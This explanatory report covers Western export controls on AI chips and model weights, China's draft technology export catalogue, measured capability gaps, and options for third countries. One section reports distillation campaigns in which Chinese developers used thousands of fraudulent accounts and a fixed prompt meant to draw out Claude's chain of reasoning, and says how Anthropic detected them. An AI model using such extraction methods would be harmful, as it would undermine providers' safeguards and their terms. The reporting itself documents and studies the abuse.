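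American officials said that the machines had helped to make Soviet submarines quieter, and estimates of the cost to the US Navy of recovering its advantage ran into billions of dollars. The machines cannot explain the first improvement, because the Victor III class, which was noticeably quieter than earlier Soviet submarines, had been entering service since the late 1970s, before they arrived. The spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had also warned Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. In addition, much of a submarine's noise comes from its onboard machinery rather than its propellers. The machines may well have helped the Soviet Union to make better propellers afterwards, or to produce them more quickly.

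The leak is therefore certain, but its effect is still disputed. The case also suggests that more violations occur than are discovered. When Norwegian police investigated further, they found that companies in several other West European countries had been selling similar equipment to the Soviet Union since the 1970s without any inspector noticing.

### Soviet acquisition and the cost of the controls

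The best evidence on what the Soviet Union obtained came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave France about 4,000 documents on Soviet collection of Western technology. They described a central commission that gathered requests from the defence industries, assigned them to the intelligence services and recorded the results. Using this kind of evidence, the CIA said publicly in 1985 that Western technology was benefiting more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. It also said about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviet Union collected each year were unclassified.

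Both sides of the argument can use these figures. The Soviet Union got a great deal despite the embargo, and licensing would not have stopped most of the documents it collected. But its planners probably would not have paid for such a large effort if they could have bought what they needed. The figures are also biased, since Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate how useful their acquisitions were. A project counted as having "benefited" might have saved three years or only a week.

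The National Academies' 1987 panel estimated that national security controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and led to the loss of 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the communist bloc only $1.4 billion. By these figures, most of the damage came from making trade with friendly countries slower and less certain.

Critics objected that the estimate relied heavily on what exporters said about their own losses. A company that loses an order may blame the licence when the reason was price. Another American company may have won the order, in which case the country lost nothing, and workers who would have filled a lost order may have found other jobs. The estimate is probably better evidence of where the costs fell than of how large they were.

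An econometric study could estimate the lost trade better than a survey by comparing how Western exports of controlled and uncontrolled goods to the Soviet bloc changed whenever CoCom revised its lists. It would still provide little evidence of the controls' benefit, because trade statistics do not record how many months the lack of a computer added to a Soviet weapons project.

### Smuggled and rented chips

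Court records give a minimum for the number of AI chips smuggled past the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. If each chip cost $30,000, that is about 5,300 chips, or 0.6 per cent of the number that BIS had approved for China by May 2026.

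Undetected smuggling is presumably much larger than detected smuggling. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a nuisance to one of China's main sources of advanced chips. A rise in prosecutions would not show which is right, because it could result from either more smuggling or better policing.

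China's total computing power is a more useful measure, since it includes any chips that got past the controls. Gomes reports figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, under which the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters in 2025 and China about 15 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent. A five-to-one American advantage is what one would expect if the controls were working, but these figures count machines by location, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

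Renting computing power may matter more than smuggling chips for some developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, rents computing power to train its models and prioritises overseas providers. After BIS issued its November rule on remote access, Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies.

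### Measuring distillation

A Chinese developer can also gain from American chips without renting any, by distilling an American model, and AI companies have begun to count such attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a further accusation in June, against Alibaba. In September Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures by developer, including Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai:

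| Anthropic's report | Developer | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three developers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
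| September 2026 | Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | |
| September 2026 | Zhipu, June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The rows cannot be added together because Alibaba's two periods overlap. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of scale, because Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each in the June figures and about 43,000 in the September figures.

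#### How Anthropic attributed the campaigns

Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular developers through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. It matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

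The Alibaba accounts shared a more obvious identifying feature. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), they all used one fixed prompt designed to draw out the model's chain of reasoning. Anthropic concluded from this that the accounts belonged to a single coordinated effort. The shared prompt is stronger evidence of coordination than of who was in charge.

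Anthropic says that Moonshot also sent about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot could have used those exchanges to train a model, but sending the requests to Claude also meant it didn't have to answer them itself.

American security agencies support the general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*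 (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry says the accusations have no basis in fact or law. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

It seems well established that large-scale copying took place, but exchange counts do not measure how much it helped. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of the 40 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch, but it is a lot for post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how a model reasons and carries out particular tasks.

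Anthropic argues that observers see Chinese models improving quickly and wrongly conclude that the chip controls have failed, when much of the improvement comes from distilling American models. This is plausible, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. The claim can at least now be tested. The Business Times cites people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot who say that better safeguards against distillation have slowed both companies. If so, distillation had been contributing to their progress. Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, so the effect of one company's safeguards may not last.

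### How far behind Chinese models are

The capability gap between American and Chinese models is the closest thing to a direct measure of the controls' results. Evaluators usually express it in months. They test a new Chinese model, find the American model that performs about as well, and count back to the American model's release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the Commerce Department, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

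p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the results. This improves on a plain average because a model gets more credit for solving a task that few others can solve. CAISI (2026) scored V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

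CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about level with models only two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's admission in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, and 32 to 71 on a set of hacking challenges. Developers cannot prepare for a private test, and nearly every good model now does well on the mathematics benchmarks. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its figure the more credible of the two for difficult work.

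CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, found a smaller gap. Zhipu released this open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it lagged by roughly six months overall and four in hacking. Zhipu placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But on PortBench it scored 42, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

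| Source | What it compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in hacking, July 2026 | About 4 months |

Longer series give similar numbers but differ on how the gap is changing. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, while an independent index cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* showed it holding steady.

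CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and whose political leaders welcome favorable results. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. That is a reason to check CAISI's choice of tests, but only a weak reason to doubt the scores. CAISI also reported a smaller gap in July, which did not make the department look good.

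#### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release. They looked only at hacking and did not convert the result into months. On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated network attack. They also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

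CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21 on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models is much clearer, since Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. An attacker who can download it and try repeatedly may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison is therefore fair for a government worried about stolen weights, but less fair for one worried about ordinary customers.

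#### Figures from October to December 2026

The newest figures are weaker evidence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. A percentage like this depends almost entirely on the test, as V4 Pro's mathematics scores show. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecast that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

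Release dates provide other recent evidence. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the November rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027. Both estimates are anonymous and were made within days of the rule. The rule also cannot have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its original date, since it took effect only on 19 November.

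### What explains the gap

A lag of about seven months is consistent with the controls having preserved an American lead. In some cases, it is easy to see how the controls hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Moonshot's source said that computing capacity inside China could not replace what the company rents abroad. The high price of H200s on China's unofficial market also suggests that the controls limit access to computing power.

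It is harder to show that the lead would have disappeared without controls. Epoch AI finds that the United States has developed every model at the frontier since 2023. British, French and Japanese developers have therefore also been behind, although they could buy American chips freely, so access to chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier. American companies also had an early start and a great deal of money, which would have given them some lead over China whatever BIS did.

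As part of its industrial policy, Beijing also contributed to China's chip shortage by holding up imports of H200s that Washington had approved. Attributing the whole shortage to American controls would therefore overstate their success.

The other reading is that the controls have mainly led China to do without American chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Gomes argues that restrictions push demand towards smuggling, foreign data centres and suppliers whom Western governments cannot monitor. India's PARAM computer is a precedent that supports this view. But Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry before 2022, so some of this investment would have happened anyway, and the substitutes do not yet match American chips because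 they still struggle with long training runs.

Both readings may be right over different periods. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions later. In that case the controls give the United States more time, and whether that justifies them depends on how it uses the time. A four-month lead in hacking is valuable only if software companies spend those months fixing the flaws that the best models find.

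#### Why there is no comparison case

China has been under chip controls since October 2022, and nobody can observe the models it would have had in 2026 without them. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, but there is no similar country without controls to compare with China. Comparing China before and after 2022 does not help much, because the large language models the controls now target barely existed as commercial products before then. The controls have also changed almost every year, and chip prices, distillation and Beijing's import policy have changed too.

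The November rule offers a partial way round this, because it hits some developers harder than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Suppose that both groups used to release a major model every six months. If the exposed group's interval rises to 12 months in 2027 and the other group's to 8, the estimated effect of the rule is

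(12 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 4 months.

The two extra months that both groups share would be due to something else, such as better safeguards against distillation. With so few developers, one failed training run could distort the result. Distillation may also affect the groups unequally, and exposed companies could borrow capacity from the others. This comparison would still be better evidence than a single national gap.

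The estimate would improve if researchers knew how much computing power went into each Chinese flagship model, whose chips it was trained on and in which country, and what share of its post-training data came from American models. Developers rarely publish this. BIS could collect some of it from the data centres that apply for licences under the November rule, and AI companies could share their distillation counts in a common format, by month and by model. Chan's preferred test is the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. If such a model came within a few months of the frontier on private benchmarks, and its developer had not distilled an American model, that would be strong evidence for substitution. If Chinese developers kept failing to train such a model while their models trained on rented Nvidia chips did well, that would greatly strengthen the case that the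 controls preserve a lead.

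## Working under China's export rules as well

China also licenses technology exports, and its rules matter to foreign partners that use Chinese models instead of or alongside American ones, as many do. According to National Law Review, in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different companies' models.

### How China licenses exports

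The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Exporters apply for licences to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026) sets out the procedure for certain legged robots, which come under control on 29 December 2026. The exporter must state on the customs declaration that the goods are dual-use and give their control code. If a robot falls just short of the limits, the exporter must still declare its specifications. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they query a doubtful declaration.

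China's export rules also bind foreigners who handle Chinese goods. MOFCOM's *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), a notice issued in February, bars Chinese exporters from sending dual-use items to 20 Japanese organisations and bars anyone abroad from passing them dual-use items of Chinese origin. A Thai company therefore may not sell Chinese-made dual-use parts to Mitsubishi's shipbuilding company, much as American re-export rules would stop it selling American parts to a firm on the Entity List.

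Know-how comes under the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which dates from 2001. The laws behind the catalogue are separate from the dual-use regime, as the law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They can export other technology once they have registered the contract.

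A licence to export restricted technology from China takes two applications. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and MOFCOM and the science ministry have 30 working days to consider the request. The exporter can't begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer until it has that letter, whereas an American exporter can settle the price before applying. After signing the contract, the Chinese exporter submits it and waits up to 15 working days for the licence itself. The contract has no effect until the licence is issued.

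### TikTok and Manus

In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American business was sold to an American buyer. Beijing then added algorithms to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could still sell its American offices and accounts, but a buyer would need Chinese approval to get the software that chooses each user's videos. That software accounted for much of the business's value, so Beijing gained influence over the sale without forbidding it. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors, which was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

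Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that MOFCOM examined the deal, and that the deal was then reversed as a result of a security review led by China's economic planning agency. Beijing used its powers over investment in that case. Since October 2026, exporters have also had to register any deal that gives a foreign party ownership or control of listed technology in China.

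ChinaTalk concludes that a company can no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its legal home. That may overstate the rule, because a start-up that moved its code and engineers abroad years ago could argue that it has no technology left in China. A start-up that did the same now would have to register the transfer to its new foreign parent.

### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries. The prohibited ones include powerful tools for generating malicious code, agents for defence and core government systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data.

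The most important restricted entry covers the core technology of leading models: their weights, source code and architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure at the time of export

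The first figure is the one BIS used in January 2025, but no Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The largest training runs were at about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, pass the second test. The two tests give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of themselves for each token. One of Alibaba's has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. By the usual formula, it would reach the operations limit only after training on

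10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 175 trillion, several times what developers normally use.

The third test is much vaguer. The measures include training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the draft does not say whose ranking counts. A small, cheap model could therefore need a licence because it was popular. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run faster. It supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, so it might count as core technology of a top-ten model.

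#### What counts as an export

MOFCOM requires a licence when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese developer needs no licence to let a Brazilian company use its model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the company receives no restricted technology. Small versions that run on a customer's own device are also exempt. The developer would need a licence to install the unpublished weights of a restricted model in the Brazilian company's data centre. If it installed them in its own data centre in Brazil, it could get an "automatic" licence, which MOFCOM presents as little more than a formality.

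The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that these exemptions suit Beijing's interests. A foreign customer of a hosted service still depends on the Chinese provider, unlike one that holds the weights.

The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so anyone can keep using the published weights of Kimi K3. Publishing a new restricted model would need a licence, though again an automatic one. According to MOFCOM, the developer could go ahead as soon as it had reported the release. Colville cautions that no such procedure yet exists for technology, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. That wait would hardly matter for a model that took months to train. But MOFCOM could slow the process later, and it has used slow licensing before. In 2025, delays in ordinary rare-earth licences severely disrupted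 foreign supply.

Only restricted technology qualifies for automatic licences. A developer could apparently not publish a new model trained on core data at all.

#### What is already in force

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of all 40 technologies, including transfers already under way on that date. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), requires registration when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. Exporters must name the recipient and the country, and state the technology's purpose and expected price.

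It is unclear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. An open licence permits use abroad, and ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

The ministries took comments until 15 November and had not published a final list by early December, so the bans and licence requirements are still proposals.

### China's draft and American rules compared

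| | China's October 2026 draft | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model hosted at home | No licence | Normally no licence, but Commerce required one for two models in June 2026 |
| Unpublished weights sent to a foreign customer | Licence if the model meets one of the three tests | Licence only because of the destination, customer or use, or a letter from BIS |
| Weights in the developer's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence | As for other unpublished weights |
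| First publication of weights | Automatic licence, or a ban for prohibited technology | Generally no licence |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Generally exempt |
| Foreign purchase of a developer | Registration now, and probably a licence later | Mainly a matter for investment review |
| Computing power | Licence for some technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence for many advanced chips and for large-scale rental to Chinese companies |

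On paper, China's draft rules are stricter about model weights than current American rules and more lenient about hosted access. China's position is also clearer for users of hosted models, because American providers rely on old advisory opinions that did not prevent the June order. But that clarity comes only from a ministry spokesperson's statement about a draft, and the Chinese government has many other ways to pressure a Chinese company.

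American rules sort foreign countries into groups. MOFCOM says its draft is not aimed at any country, but the state news agency report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) also quotes a promise of easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Membership could in time become China's equivalent of the American groups of close partners.

### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

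Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, chip-making and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 MOFCOM claimed control over some foreign products that contain them. Geopolitechs lists two kinds, those made with more than a set amount of Chinese rare earths and those made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Mayer Brown (2025) compares these controls with the American rules on foreign goods that contain American parts or are made with American equipment.

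China's threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value, while the American one is usually 25 per cent. A Korean factory selling a $100 magnet to Germany could have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese materials made up 10 cents of the price. Mayer Brown also observes that the Chinese rules covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of their importance to national security.

The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them in November as part of the trade truce in which Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule. The truce is set to run through January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). If it collapses, the Korean factory might need Chinese permission to sell its magnets, and it might also have to check whether firms on American lists own half of its customer.

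### Conflicting duties

A company that uses technology from both blocs can often obey both sets of rules, but it has to tell both governments about its business. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might buy American chips and run unpublished Chinese weights on them. BIS's November rule requires its chip supplier to know which Chinese companies rent computing power there, and the Chinese developer has to tell MOFCOM who is receiving the weights and why. If the operator turns away Chinese tenants to keep its supply of chips, it may also lose the developer's business.

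Sometimes one government rejects another's demand. In August 2026, China's justice ministry found that the EU had improperly claimed jurisdiction in its investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). European officials could then ask a company with offices in both places for records, and Chinese officials could regard that request as unlawful.

Countries that build "sovereign" models may still face these problems. The Emirati model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Alibaba's Qwen models. National Law Review argues that such a model inherits the legal risks of the model it is built on.

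### What GPS and Galileo suggest

Woodward and Rogoyski compare dependence on frontier AI with dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny it in a crisis after that. In response, Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored its older system, GLONASS. Together the three cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of a cut-off makes even allies build duplicates, because they never fully trust a promise of access. They think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the private companies that supply it answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

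The comparison with Galileo helps explain why allies want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they can build one. Galileo began offering services in 2016, more than 15 years after Europe started planning it. It was still useful because a receiver needs roughly the same signal every year, whereas an AI model that arrived 15 years late would be useless. An ordinary phone can also use several satellite systems at once at almost no extra cost, while a company that switches models has to test its software again.

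### The options for third countries

#### Guaranteed access

A government can ask Washington to promise notice before it cuts off access. This is the only option that keeps the best American models available, and it costs little money. But Washington may ask for limits on Chinese technology in return, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, so a guarantee from one bloc can weaken access to the other.

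#### Local hosting

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that government-controlled computers for running models would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. These computers protect sensitive data and keep services running if a foreign provider closes an account, but the government still needs weights that nobody can withdraw. If it wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines, the developer will need an ordinary licence under the October draft, because the automatic licence is for the developer's own cloud.

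#### Open weights

Neither government can recall a published model from a user who has downloaded it, which makes open weights the best reserve for most countries. The reserve still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights fill 2.8 trillion bytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds about 141 billion, so the weights alone need

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 19.9,

or 20 chips. Three servers with eight chips each would hold them, with some memory to spare for users' requests. A bank can afford that, but it has to get the chips from an American company.

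Beijing could also hold back the next version of a Chinese open-weight model, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

#### Pooled regional capacity

Several countries can share the cost of a large computing centre. The EU plans four or five, with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would together have fewer than the 550,000 in a single centre belonging to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The EU would still import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. Pooling would give smaller members computing power they could not afford alone, but members would have to agree on who gets priority if a crisis makes them all need it at once.

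#### Domestic models

Training a frontier model at home is out of reach for nearly every country. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, before the cost of the data centre. Older abilities do become cheaper quickly. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a country would need

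(1/2)^(24/8) = 1/8

of the original amount. It could then build a model for routine work such as sorting security alerts, though it might face attackers with newer ones. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs only a few million dollars and is a better use of a small budget, as long as nobody expects it to provide independence.

### Are fears of a cut-off overstated?

There are good reasons to think a long cut-off is unlikely. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lobby against one. The June order kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks. Beijing wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models, and Colville judges that its draft is meant more to monitor open releases than to obstruct them. A sceptic could also argue that Galileo was a very expensive precaution, since Washington never switched off GPS for Europe.

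Woodward and Rogoyski accept that companies and their foreign users depend on each other, but reply that the June order overrode the companies' commercial interests. They also accept that most successful hackers still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A ministry should probably fix those failings before it buys a reserve model.

How much to spend depends on what an interruption would cost. Suppose a hospital group would lose $2 million a day without its main model, for 18 days, and puts the chance of this at 10 per cent a year. Its expected loss is

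0.1 × 18 × $2 million = $3.6 million a year.

A reserve model that prevented 60 per cent of the loss would be worth $2.16 million a year, so the group should pay $1 million for one. If the chance were 2 per cent, the reserve would be worth about $430,000, and the group should instead download an open-weight model, test it on its own work and arrange to rent computers if it needs them. That plan depends on finding computers to rent when every other customer of the same provider is looking for them too.
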